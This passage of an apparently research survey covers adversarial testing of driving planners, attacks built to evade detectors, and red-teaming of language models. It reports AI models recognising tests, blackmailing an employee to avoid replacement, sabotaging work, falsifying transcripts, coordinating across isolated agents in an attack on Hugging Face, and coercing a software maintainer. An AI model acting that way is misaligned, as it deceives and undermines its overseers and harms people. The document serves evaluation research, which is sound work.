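*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) lets the adversary move every vehicle in a recorded traffic scene except the one driven by the tested planner. Its program, STRIVE, first trains a model on real driving data to learn how vehicles move together. The model represents each vehicle's future movements by a short list of numbers and assigns a probability to each list. STRIVE then adjusts these lists to make a vehicle collide with the planner's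 vehicle, while penalizing unlikely movements and large departures from the recording.

The training data contained no collisions, so a strong penalty made them hard to cause. Rempe and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty for whichever vehicle was closest to hitting the planner's vehicle. The traffic model restricts this attacking vehicle less than the surrounding ones, but the attacker must still steer and accelerate like a real vehicle.

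STRIVE then runs a second search for a path that would have let the tested car avoid the crash, and discards the scenario if it finds none. On scenes preselected as likely to produce useful collisions, a simple rule-based planner crashed in 27.4% of the altered versions, compared with 1.2% of the originals. The second search found a way to avoid the crash in 86.8% of these cases.

To measure realism, the researchers compared STRIVE with an attack that controlled one vehicle without using the traffic model. Here, the tested car simply replayed its recorded path:

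| Measure | Without traffic model | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking vehicle's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Attacking vehicle hits a non-drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance from the nearest real path | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Unlikelihood under the traffic model (negative log-likelihood) | 962.9 | 323.4 |
| Crashes with an escape | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE does better on all four measures. It has an advantage on the fourth because it optimizes against the same traffic model that measure uses, but the first three don't depend on that model. STRIVE's attacking vehicle still hit a non-drivable area in about one crash in nine.

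The team then used the scenarios to choose better settings for the rule-based planner. These are its collision rates on scenes held back from tuning:

| Settings | Ordinary scenes | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ordinary scenes | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| Tuned on both kinds together | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Separate settings for dangerous situations | 4.6% | 54.3% |

Using one group of settings for everything made ordinary driving worse. In the last row, a learned classifier avoided this by deciding when to switch to the settings for dangerous situations. The generated scenarios exposed a design flaw that tuning could not fix. The planner could not change lanes, so most of the remaining head-on and rear collisions happened under every setting the researchers tried.

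### Scenarios from a causal graph

A model trained on recorded traffic may need a lot of data to learn why a rare crash happens. *CausalAF* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2021) supplies some of that knowledge as a causal graph. In one scenario, a parked vehicle blocks a self-driving car's view of a pedestrian crossing the road. The graph has an arrow from the parked vehicle to the car, and arrows from the car and the pedestrian to the collision.

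CausalAF adds objects to the scene one at a time, always adding causes before their effects. When it places an object, it considers only that object's direct causes, so irrelevant vehicles cannot influence the choice. It then learns from simulated runs which arrangements bring the car too close to something else.

After training, the share of generated scenarios that ended in a collision was:

| Situation | CausalAF without the two rules | Learning to Collide, an earlier generator | CausalAF |
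|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle runs a red light | 29% | 63% | 98% |
| A parked vehicle hides a pedestrian | 35% | 69% | 83% |
| A parked vehicle hides oncoming traffic | 53% | 85% | 91% |

As the researchers added irrelevant vehicles, the version without the rules found fewer collisions, while the full version performed about as well as before. These results show that the graph makes the search more efficient, but a collision rate doesn't measure how realistic the scenarios are. Ding and colleagues tried to ensure realism through the simulator. Its car brakes for any obstacle it detects, so it can crash only if something blocks its sensors until it is too late to stop.

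They also trained driving programs with four learning algorithms, once on ordinary scenarios and once on CausalAF's. The ranges below cover all four algorithms in all three situations:

| Scenarios in the test | Collisions after ordinary training | Collisions after training on CausalAF's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2–12% | 0–3% |
| From two other generators | 44–87% | 1–6% |
| From CausalAF | 80–98% | 7–16% |

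The improvement on the other generators' scenarios shows that the programs had learned more than the patterns particular to CausalAF's scenarios. Unlike STRIVE's planner, they also crashed less in ordinary scenarios. But every test used the same three situations in a simple two-dimensional simulator, and a program can lower its collision rate just by driving more cautiously. Ding and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it assumes the graph is correct, which may not be true in complicated traffic.

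### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A likely failure in a simulator may still be a false alarm if the simulator is wrong. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a small number of expensive tests on the target system to correct the results of a cheap substitute. For each candidate scenario, they estimate the risk from similar scenarios:

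estimated risk = R + β(S_all − S_paired)

R is the average risk predicted by a model trained on the target tests. S_paired is the substitute's average risk on the same scenarios, and S_all is its average over a larger sample. The factor β depends on how closely the two systems' risks vary together. If R is 0.6, S_paired is 0.4, S_all is 0.5 and β is 0.8, the estimate is 0.68. If the substitute gives no useful information about that kind of scenario, β is 0 and the estimate stays at 0.6.

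The program favors scenarios unlike those already tested, keeps the ones with a high estimated risk, runs a varied batch of them on the target, and updates its model. The targets included a four-legged robot, for which the substitute was a physics simulation, and recordings of real drives, for which the substitutes were synthetic copies. With the same number of target tests, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods, including severe failures that those methods missed.

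### Rare events in a model of ordinary traffic

Critics can object that a model of ordinary traffic gives low probabilities to the events that cause accidents. STRIVE, for example, could hardly produce collisions until it relaxed the traffic model for the attacking vehicle. In the earlier two-path example, the swerve would be the most likely failure if the model had underestimated its probability by a factor of 1,000. Few datasets contain enough last-second swerves to rule out an error that large.

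Treating repeated errors as independent can also make a plausible failure look almost impossible. Suppose a sensor's error is normally distributed and stays at two standard deviations for ten steps. If the error at each step is independent, this sequence is about two billionths as likely as ten steps with no error. But if a single lasting miscalibration causes the errors, it is about 14% as likely.

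Warner and colleagues try to avoid measuring real sensor noise by treating their noise model as an upper limit set by a safety requirement. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. However, their model scores each step's error separately. A miscalibrated sensor could stay within the required standard deviation at every step and still produce long runs of similar errors, to which the search assigns extremely low probability.

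Measures of how well a generator covers possible failures have a similar weakness. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) measures how well generated failures match the most common kinds ("density") and how much of the variety they include ("coverage"). Both measures compare the generated failures with a reference distribution. If that distribution comes from a simulator with the wrong probabilities, a generator can score well and still miss failures that are common in reality.

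The failures a search can find also depend on what the tester allows to vary. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that users of simulation-based searches generally choose the scenario parameters themselves, without drawing directly on crash records. If they leave out parked vehicles, the search cannot generate a scenario in which one hides a pedestrian, whatever probability model it uses.

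Using probabilities to rank failures is therefore safer than using them to discard failures. A tester can rank the same failures under several disturbance models, such as one with independent sensor errors and one with errors that persist, and investigate any failure that ranks high under at least one model.

### Illusory attacks

An attacker can also make false data look ordinary on purpose. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, study an adversary that falsifies what a system observes while keeping the observations consistent with how its environment normally behaves. Their attack solves:

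minimize the system's expected reward, subject to KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε

Here ρ is the distribution of observations and actions without an attack, and ρ_ν is the distribution under attack ν. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. It measures how easily an ideal observer could tell the two distributions apart, and it is 0 when the observer can only guess.

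In their simplest example, the system sees one of two states and chooses an action, earning 1 on average without an attack. The rewards below reproduce their results:

| True state | Probability | Reward for the right action | Attack that always lies shows | Undetectable attack shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2 | B | B |
| B | 2/3 | 0.5 | A | A half of the time, B otherwise |

The attack that always lies reduces the reward to 0, but the system sees A two thirds of the time instead of one third. The divergence is 0.23, so after 20 independent rounds an ideal observer would typically have evidence of about 100 to 1 in favor of an attack. The undetectable attack keeps the usual proportions and still reduces the average reward to 1/6.

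In longer tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, an undetectable attack can begin by showing the system the mirror image of the true starting position. It then simulates and displays how this imaginary pole would respond to each action. The system balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested learned attacks on four simulated control tasks. All the attacks in this table had the same cap on how much they could change each observation, and some also had a consistency limit:

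| Task | Reward without attack | Reward with size cap only | Detected | Reward with consistency limit too | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| Balance a pole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| Run on two legs (HalfCheetah) | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hop on one leg | 958 | −762 | 95.6% | −261 | 1.6% |

The researchers set the detector to flag about 3% of normal runs, so it flagged the consistent attacks about as rarely as normal behavior. They also adjusted the consistency limit to the detector's sensitivity in each task, so a better detector might catch more of these attacks.

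People had similar difficulty. Ten graduate students watched short videos of the pendulum and pole tasks and marked those in which the system seemed different from the one in an introductory video. They marked 34% of the normal videos, 32% of those with consistent attacks and over 80% of those with the other attacks. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference between the rates for normal videos and consistent attacks.

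The consistency limit made the attacks less damaging in every task, as expected when the search covers fewer attacks. But if detecting an attack triggers a safe shutdown, a weaker attack can do more harm on average if it is detected less often. In the hopping task, the attack with only a size cap lowered the reward by 1,720 but escaped detection in 4.4% of runs. If the attack did the same damage in every run without a shutdown, and a shutdown prevented all of that damage, the average loss would be about 76. The same calculation gives about 1,200 for the consistent attack.

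Testers should therefore attack the system together with its monitor and count only the harm that remains after the monitor responds. If nothing monitors the observations, or detection comes too late to help, the attack without the consistency limit is still the more harmful one. The consistent attacker also needs to know how the environment responds to the system's actions, which may be hard to learn outside a simulation.

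Making the system more robust gave little protection against large changes to its observations. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to observations so that small changes matter less, improved performance under attack by 61% when changes were capped at 0.05 but by only 15% when they were capped at 0.2. Better detectors could help against imperfect attacks, but even an ideal one would miss an attack that leaves the distribution of observations unchanged. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend securing sensors and other hardware as well.

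## Realistic scenarios in red-teaming language models

An illusory attack works only if the false observations fit together. Situations invented to test a language model must be consistent too, because a model may identify a situation as a test if its details don't match. Consistency is hardest to achieve when the model works as an agent, because the test has to supply the model's whole working environment, including instructions, emails, files, tools and tool outputs. Each of these may look real on its own even if they could not all occur together.

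Language models now do much of the red-teaming of other language models. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario and simulates the users and tool results. A judge model then scores the tested model's behavior. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Checking a scenario for consistency

A tester can check whether a scenario is realistic by asking who could have written each message, what that person could have known at the time, whether the files, dates and tools are consistent with each other, and whether the system would have the same access in deployment.

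Suppose a tester wants to know whether an office agent will admit a mistake. The agent handles invoices for a furniture company and has paid a timber supplier twice. It now has to write its weekly report to Dana, the finance manager. A first draft of the scenario has several problems:

| Draft | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| At 9:10 on Tuesday, Priya in accounting emails the agent about the double payment. The bank log puts the second payment at 11:40 that day. | Priya knows about a payment that hasn't happened yet. | Move the second payment to Monday, and change the ledger and the supplier's receipt to match. |
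| The invoice is for €4,200, but both payments are for €4,800. | The files disagree and nobody mentions it. | Make both payments €4,200. |
| The head of the company writes that nobody will check the agent's work this week. | People rarely have a reason to tell office software this. | Delete the message. Dana's calendar shows that she is traveling. |
| The agent has a tool that deletes the bank's records. | A company cannot delete its bank's records, so a deployed agent would not have this tool. | Remove it. The agent can still leave the double payment out of its report. |
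| The inbox holds three emails, all about the payment. | A real inbox would contain other work. | Add ordinary emails from the same week. |

The first problem is a form of foresight, like lowering the noon price only on days when the evening price will be high. An auditor model can easily make this mistake because it writes Priya's email with access to the later contents of the bank log and the purpose of the test. To avoid this, the auditor should write each message using only information that the message's supposed author had seen by then.

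The scenario should keep some errors, because real files contain them. The wrong amount could remain if someone might have mistyped it and the other characters react as colleagues would. Repairing the scenario also makes the agent's mistake easier to overlook, so if the report leaves out the double payment, the tester has to check whether the agent ever opened Priya's email before calling the omission dishonest.

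Messages from attackers need the same checks. A stranger can email the agent but wouldn't normally know the name of an internal file. But excluding every outside message that contains such a name would also exclude attacks by former employees and anyone who has seen a leaked document.

None of the language-model studies cited here uses a transport distance, so the comparison with non-anticipative couplings is only an analogy. To apply the mathematics, researchers would need a measure of how much one conversation differs from another and a model of how conversations and files normally develop. The studies instead mostly use a language model to judge how real a scenario looks.

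### How often models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured it in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. They also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written during the tasks, both for remarks about being in an alignment test and for any reasoning about how others would oversee or grade its work:

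| Source of the transcripts | Labeled a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing the model's own goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

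The near-perfect scores in the first column are partly due to obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A model may also recognize a test when asked but not think about whether it is being tested while it works.

A model that never mentions testing may still have noticed that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the tests had become more convincing.

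Researchers can also look for signs inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of each of six models. At the best layer of every model, the probe scored a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models' activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but doesn't establish that the models use the difference. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, internal signs suggested that the model considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests.

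Training can increase this awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about joint research with OpenAI, reports that it rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one reinforcement learning run. More recent models still show it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, its report on the model's tests, says that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 calls that model's rates of awareness significant and adds that the model does not always state its suspicion.

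### What suspicion does to behavior

OpenAI states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. How much this matters varies by model, and Anthropic found only modest effects on the behavior of Claude Opus 4.8.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an account of a more direct experiment from that model's system card. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse. Other evaluations changed little. The obvious explanation is that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Another explanation, given in the card, is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. If so, the model would be just as suspicious of a real misuse attempt, and the ordinary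 test result would be more accurate than the one with the signals suppressed.

Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models usually act more safely when they recognize a test, but sometimes conclude that it measures their ability to deceive and try to pass it. They may also treat a scenario as fiction and play the part of a misaligned AI.

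An unrealistic scenario can therefore cause both kinds of error. If a model misbehaves only because it takes the scenario for a game, the result is a false alarm. If it behaves well only because it has recognized a test, the real situation without the telltale signs lies outside the search set, and the test has a blind spot. Suppose two agents suspect a test in 90% of tests and in 5% of real situations:

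| | Misbehaves when it suspects a test | Misbehaves otherwise | Rate in the test | Rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 5% | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| Agent B | 8% | 2% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The test makes A look about five times as safe as B, although A misbehaves twice as often in deployment. A moderate gain in realism wouldn't fix this. If the agents suspected only half of the tests, A would score 3% and B 5%, so A would still look safer. The test ranks them correctly only if they suspect fewer than 30% of tests.

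### Filters, rewritten scenarios and real tools

Some signs that a model is being tested come from the environment, such as a tool result that contradicts an earlier one, and others come from the task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate the two because testers can usually repair the environment, while the task may be what they need to study. They add that a suspicious task is not always a problem for the test, because the same task would arouse the same suspicion if it occurred in deployment.

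Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to remove signs in the environment that could reveal a scenario is a test. A realism classifier, itself a language model, checks each of the auditor's actions before the tested model sees it and triggers a rewrite if the action looks implausible. Anthropic's researchers also rewrote the scenario descriptions by hand. They gave people and places specific names, deleted statements that nobody was watching, and made opportunities for misbehavior appear later and less conspicuously.

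On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced mentions of testing by a median of 37.2%, the rewritten scenarios alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both methods, a model that had mentioned testing in 20% of transcripts would still do so in about 10.5%. Anthropic has no concrete evidence of how much unspoken awareness of testing fell.

Rates of misbehavior stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the less obvious opportunities, so part of the apparent improvement in safety came from a weaker test.

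Souly and colleagues made the environment more realistic by studying the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sends while it works, then rebuilding its instructions and tools inside Petri. To test the environment separately from the task, they took ordinary tasks from their institute's own use of Claude Code and ran them in the simulation. When models saw a real and a simulated transcript side by side, most did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time.

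The same environment was less convincing when it contained opportunities to sabotage safety research. 74% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged these transcripts less test-like than those from the original Petri, but all the models still found them more test-like than real use. Across all the research scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

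### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, turned these side-by-side comparisons into a score for each test transcript:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the test as real ÷ all pairs

Each pair contains the test transcript and one from real use. A score of 50% means that the judge cannot tell them apart.

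In one experiment, Petri's auditor had a library of real instructions, tool definitions and code. In five scenarios, the tested model had to fix a bug without changing the tests that checked its work, and one of those tests was impossible to pass. With the library, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged transcripts as "too clean" much less often, and flagged unrealistic users or artificial pressure less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a more complicated environment is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

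Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat at a significantly different rate in the more realistic versions. Either its suspicions had little effect on cheating, or the new versions were still not convincing enough to change those suspicions. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often in the realistic versions, but the difference was too uncertain to show a clear effect.

A scenario in which the model learns of its own shutdown and can prevent it was much harder to make realistic. Even with the real materials, the win rate was close to 0%. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

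The judge is also unreliable. *Measuring eval awareness* found that the same transcript can win or lose a comparison depending on whether the judge reads it first or second. Judges were also less certain about a test when they saw it next to another transcript than when they saw it alone. Testers can correct for the order by showing each pair in both orders, but it remains unclear whether showing transcripts alone or in pairs better matches what a model notices while it works.

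Kissane and colleagues found a more serious problem when their judge compared real conversations with one another. The judge rated harmful requests from real users as less realistic than ordinary programming work. A filter that removed everything the judge rated implausible would therefore also remove situations that do occur. Testers can check for this by running real but unusual conversations through the filter and counting how many it rejects.

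### Scenarios from real use

Testers can start from a real conversation instead of inventing most of a scenario. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details from conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. GPT-5.2 judged these replays to be tests about as rarely as it did real conversations.

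The method also produces forecasts that developers can check after release. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half between models, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. A simpler rule assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays' forecasts were closer to the actual rates than this rule's for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially.

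The researchers' largest error was in predicting how often the model would use its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something, which they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the test software and the real service, so a scenario can begin with a real conversation and still have an unrealistic environment.

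Agents make this harder, because their tools depend on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. For programming tasks inside OpenAI, the team had another model simulate the tools. A judge comparing simulated and real transcripts mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the simulator received the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a collection of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

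Replays cannot cover situations users have not yet created and, like any random sample, they usually miss very rare failures. Outside testers also lack access to a company's private records. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Google DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini models rare opportunities to scheme while working on real code. The models did programming tasks in the company's own safety code, including code that monitors models like Gemini, and the researchers added no artificial weaknesses. No model schemed unless the researchers had added prompts that encouraged it. To check that the tests weren't too weak to detect scheming, the researchers gave a model hidden goals and instructions to act more independently. It then schemed more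 often in every test.

People still have to read some transcripts. Souly and colleagues used a language model as a grader to flag possible sabotage, then reviewed a subset of the flagged cases by hand and found that none was real. The scenario had not produced a failure in these cases, so making it more realistic would not have helped. Reviewers should also read some unflagged transcripts, because the grader can miss sabotage. A scenario that convinces a human reviewer may still not convince the model being tested, which may notice different details.

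### The dispute over contrived scenarios

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in a fictional office. Each model learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the employee responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the employee in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic called another experiment in the study, in which models could let an executive die, "extremely contrived".

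Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that we can infer little from such results about how often models would blackmail people in the real world. The story put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. They distinguish capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do without instructions. Blackmail in a story written to encourage it shows that the model has the capability, but is weak evidence of the propensity.

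Summerfield and colleagues also ask for control conditions. Some experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task and to let someone shut it down, then treat any resistance as a sign of danger. They suggest testing the same kind of conflict on a harmless subject, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers just as much, the original result may show only that it handles contradictory instructions badly.

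*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a response to the blackmail study, accepts that the situations were unlikely but argues that testers need to know which harmful actions a model can produce and what kinds of situations trigger them. It also takes the similar results across companies as evidence of a real phenomenon. This second argument is weaker, because all the models faced the same story, and a story with only one way out may push very different models toward the same action. Measuring how long people need to elicit a behavior, as the post proposes, would be more informative, since a behavior that appears after a few minutes of ordinary use is more worrying than one that takes hundreds of revisions.

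In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about failure rates. They deliberately searched for scenarios in which models fail and often adjusted the details to the models they were testing. In one fictional research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because a different version of the scenario might have made the others fail. With only 20 runs, a model that never failed could also still have a failure rate of up to about 16%, by the method they use for their error bars.

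In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test. It secretly altered the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. There were too few runs to show whether suspicion made a difference, especially since the model may have had suspicions it did not write down.

Lynch and colleagues also describe a case that occurred outside any experiment. An AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a software library, to pressure him into accepting its code after he had rejected it. The incident shows that a deployed agent can try to coerce someone, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. Unlike the blackmail scenario, it also involved no secrets or threats of shutdown.

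Testers can learn more from a contrived scenario by removing its unusual features one at a time. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an automated investigator that does this. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarize a budget that recommended replacing it, and it sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs. After the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the rate fell to 0.2%. Whether the original result is a false alarm depends on what an agent could read in deployment. Companies do replace their models, and an agent might learn of such a plan from a budget, but few budgets would mention wiping the weights. A tester could keep the planned replacement, describe it as a real budget would, and measure the sabotage rate again.

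## How restrictions hide real failures, and how to check

A tester who deletes a sentence about wiping a model's weights assumes that no deployed agent will ever read one. Every restriction on a search depends on an assumption like this, and a wrong assumption can create a blind spot:

| Mistake | Example | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong equation | Education depends on age less than the tester thinks | Older applicants with little extra education |
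| Missing causal link | Losing a job also uses up savings | Applicants whose income and savings fall together |
| Unlisted information channel | Supposedly isolated agents exchange messages | Failures that take several agents |
| Changed environment | New kinds of malware appear | Programs unlike those in the old data |
| Different attacker | Someone studies a defense and rewrites the attack | Attacks made for that defense |

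A test that a language model recognizes as a test also has a changed environment, because the telltale signs are missing in deployment.

### A wrong coefficient

Suppose the tester of a lending model assumes that education depends on age through E = 0.8A + U, but the true equation is E = 0.2A + U. The tester measures a perturbation's size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the noise terms, and limits it to 1.1.

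Now compare two applicants who differ by 1 in age and have the same U. By the true equation, their education differs by 0.2. The size of this change is 1, so it belongs in the search set. By the assumed equation, education should differ by 0.8. The tester's program accounts for the missing 0.6 by inferring that U fell by that amount:

size = √(1² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.17

The program therefore excludes an ordinary difference between applicants. It also allows a change of 1 in age and 0.8 in education, which it should exclude. The assumed equation gives this change a size of 1, but its true size is 1.17.

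How this affects the worst case depends on what makes the lending model fail. These are the largest changes within the limit of 1.1:

| The model fails when this grows | By the assumed equation | By the true equation |
|---|---|---|
| A − E | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| A + E | 2.27 | 1.72 |

The test understates the worst case by a fifth if the model is sensitive to the gap between age and education, and overstates it by about a third if the model is sensitive to their sum.

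Leaving out a causal link is the same mistake, because it amounts to assuming a coefficient of 0. If the true coefficient is 0.6, a change of 1 in age and 0.6 in education again appears to have size 1.17.

Recent data can reveal the error. The noise the tester infers is E − 0.8A, which equals U − 0.6A, so it falls as age rises. If A and U are standard normal, the correlation is −0.51. But data collected before the coefficient changed won't reveal the error. The check also fails if the tester got the 0.8 by fitting a line to data in which an unrecorded cause affects both variables, because the fit makes the inferred noise uncorrelated with age even when the coefficient does not describe the effect of age.

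### Agents that were meant to be isolated

Testers can also be wrong about who knows what, as with the noon price that contained real information from power plant operators. In a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to communicate through a shared service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information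 for the group.

A safety test that examines one agent at a time cannot find this kind of failure. Suppose a harmful act requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one:

| Agents | Chance that some agent can carry out the act |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.0001% |
| 1,200 isolated agents | 0.12% |
| 1,200 agents that share discoveries | over 99.99% |

The chance for a single agent is the same in all three rows. A tester who multiplies it by the number of agents gets the figure in the second row, which is wrong by a factor of more than 800 if the agents can communicate.

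Reading the logs may not reveal such a channel. METR had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, but these left out a small fraction of the activity. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. A tester can instead run a separate test that lets the agents share information. If the results are much worse, the system's safety depends on keeping the agents apart, and the tester needs direct evidence that the isolation works.

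### Attacks that were absent from training

Training a model against one kind of attack may not protect it against others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained image classifiers against capped changes to each pixel. They then attacked the models in six other ways, such as adding snow or fog, or warping the picture. A score of 100 means that a model did about as well as models trained against the attack in question:

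| Pixel cap in training (out of 255) | Accuracy without attack | Score against capped pixel changes | Average score against six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Raising the cap from 4 to 16 made the models better against the attack they were trained on but worse against unseen ones. Someone who tested only the first attack would have missed the decline. Training against two kinds of pixel change at once raised the best average score against unseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

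Testing more kinds of distortion better predicts how a model will perform in the real world. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which tested image models with 23 kinds of perturbation, cites earlier findings that robustness to artificial distortions is only weakly correlated with robustness to natural changes in the data, but that the correlation is much stronger when the tests include a broad range of distortions.

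Malware detectors face both new attacks and a changing environment. In the data used in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026), between 27% and 50% of each month's Windows malware families had not appeared the month before. A likelihood limit learned from one month's programs could therefore exclude many real programs the next month.

Li and colleagues attacked a detector built to keep up with such changes. It turns each program into an image and classifies the image. Projected gradient descent changed the pixels of these images directly, while MalGuise, a more realistic attack, changed the programs themselves and kept them working. The table shows how often malware that the detector had caught escaped after the attack:

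| Adversarial training | Pixel changes | Changes to working programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% |
| Against pixel changes | 3.2% at best | no consistent improvement |
| Against changes to working programs | 100% | 3–5% |

The failures behind the 100% in the last row may not be real, since the altered images need not correspond to any working program. The lack of improvement in the row above matters more to a defender, because it means the usual adversarial training did not protect the detector against programs an attacker could actually send. Even against pixel changes, the protection depended on the cap. When the attack used a cap four times as large as the one in training, the best of these detectors missed 70% of the malware on average, compared with 9% after training with the larger cap. Both figures are for a detector set to flag 2% of harmless programs.

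The 13% for the undefended detector may also be too low. MalGuise evaded a different detector more than 90% of the time, and Li and colleagues think the undefended detector's scores gave the search little guidance. If so, a better search might find failures in the same search set that MalGuise missed.

An unexpected attacker can succeed even when every input is plausible. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of the time. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, which had not prepared it for an opponent like this.

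### Defenses that passed fixed tests

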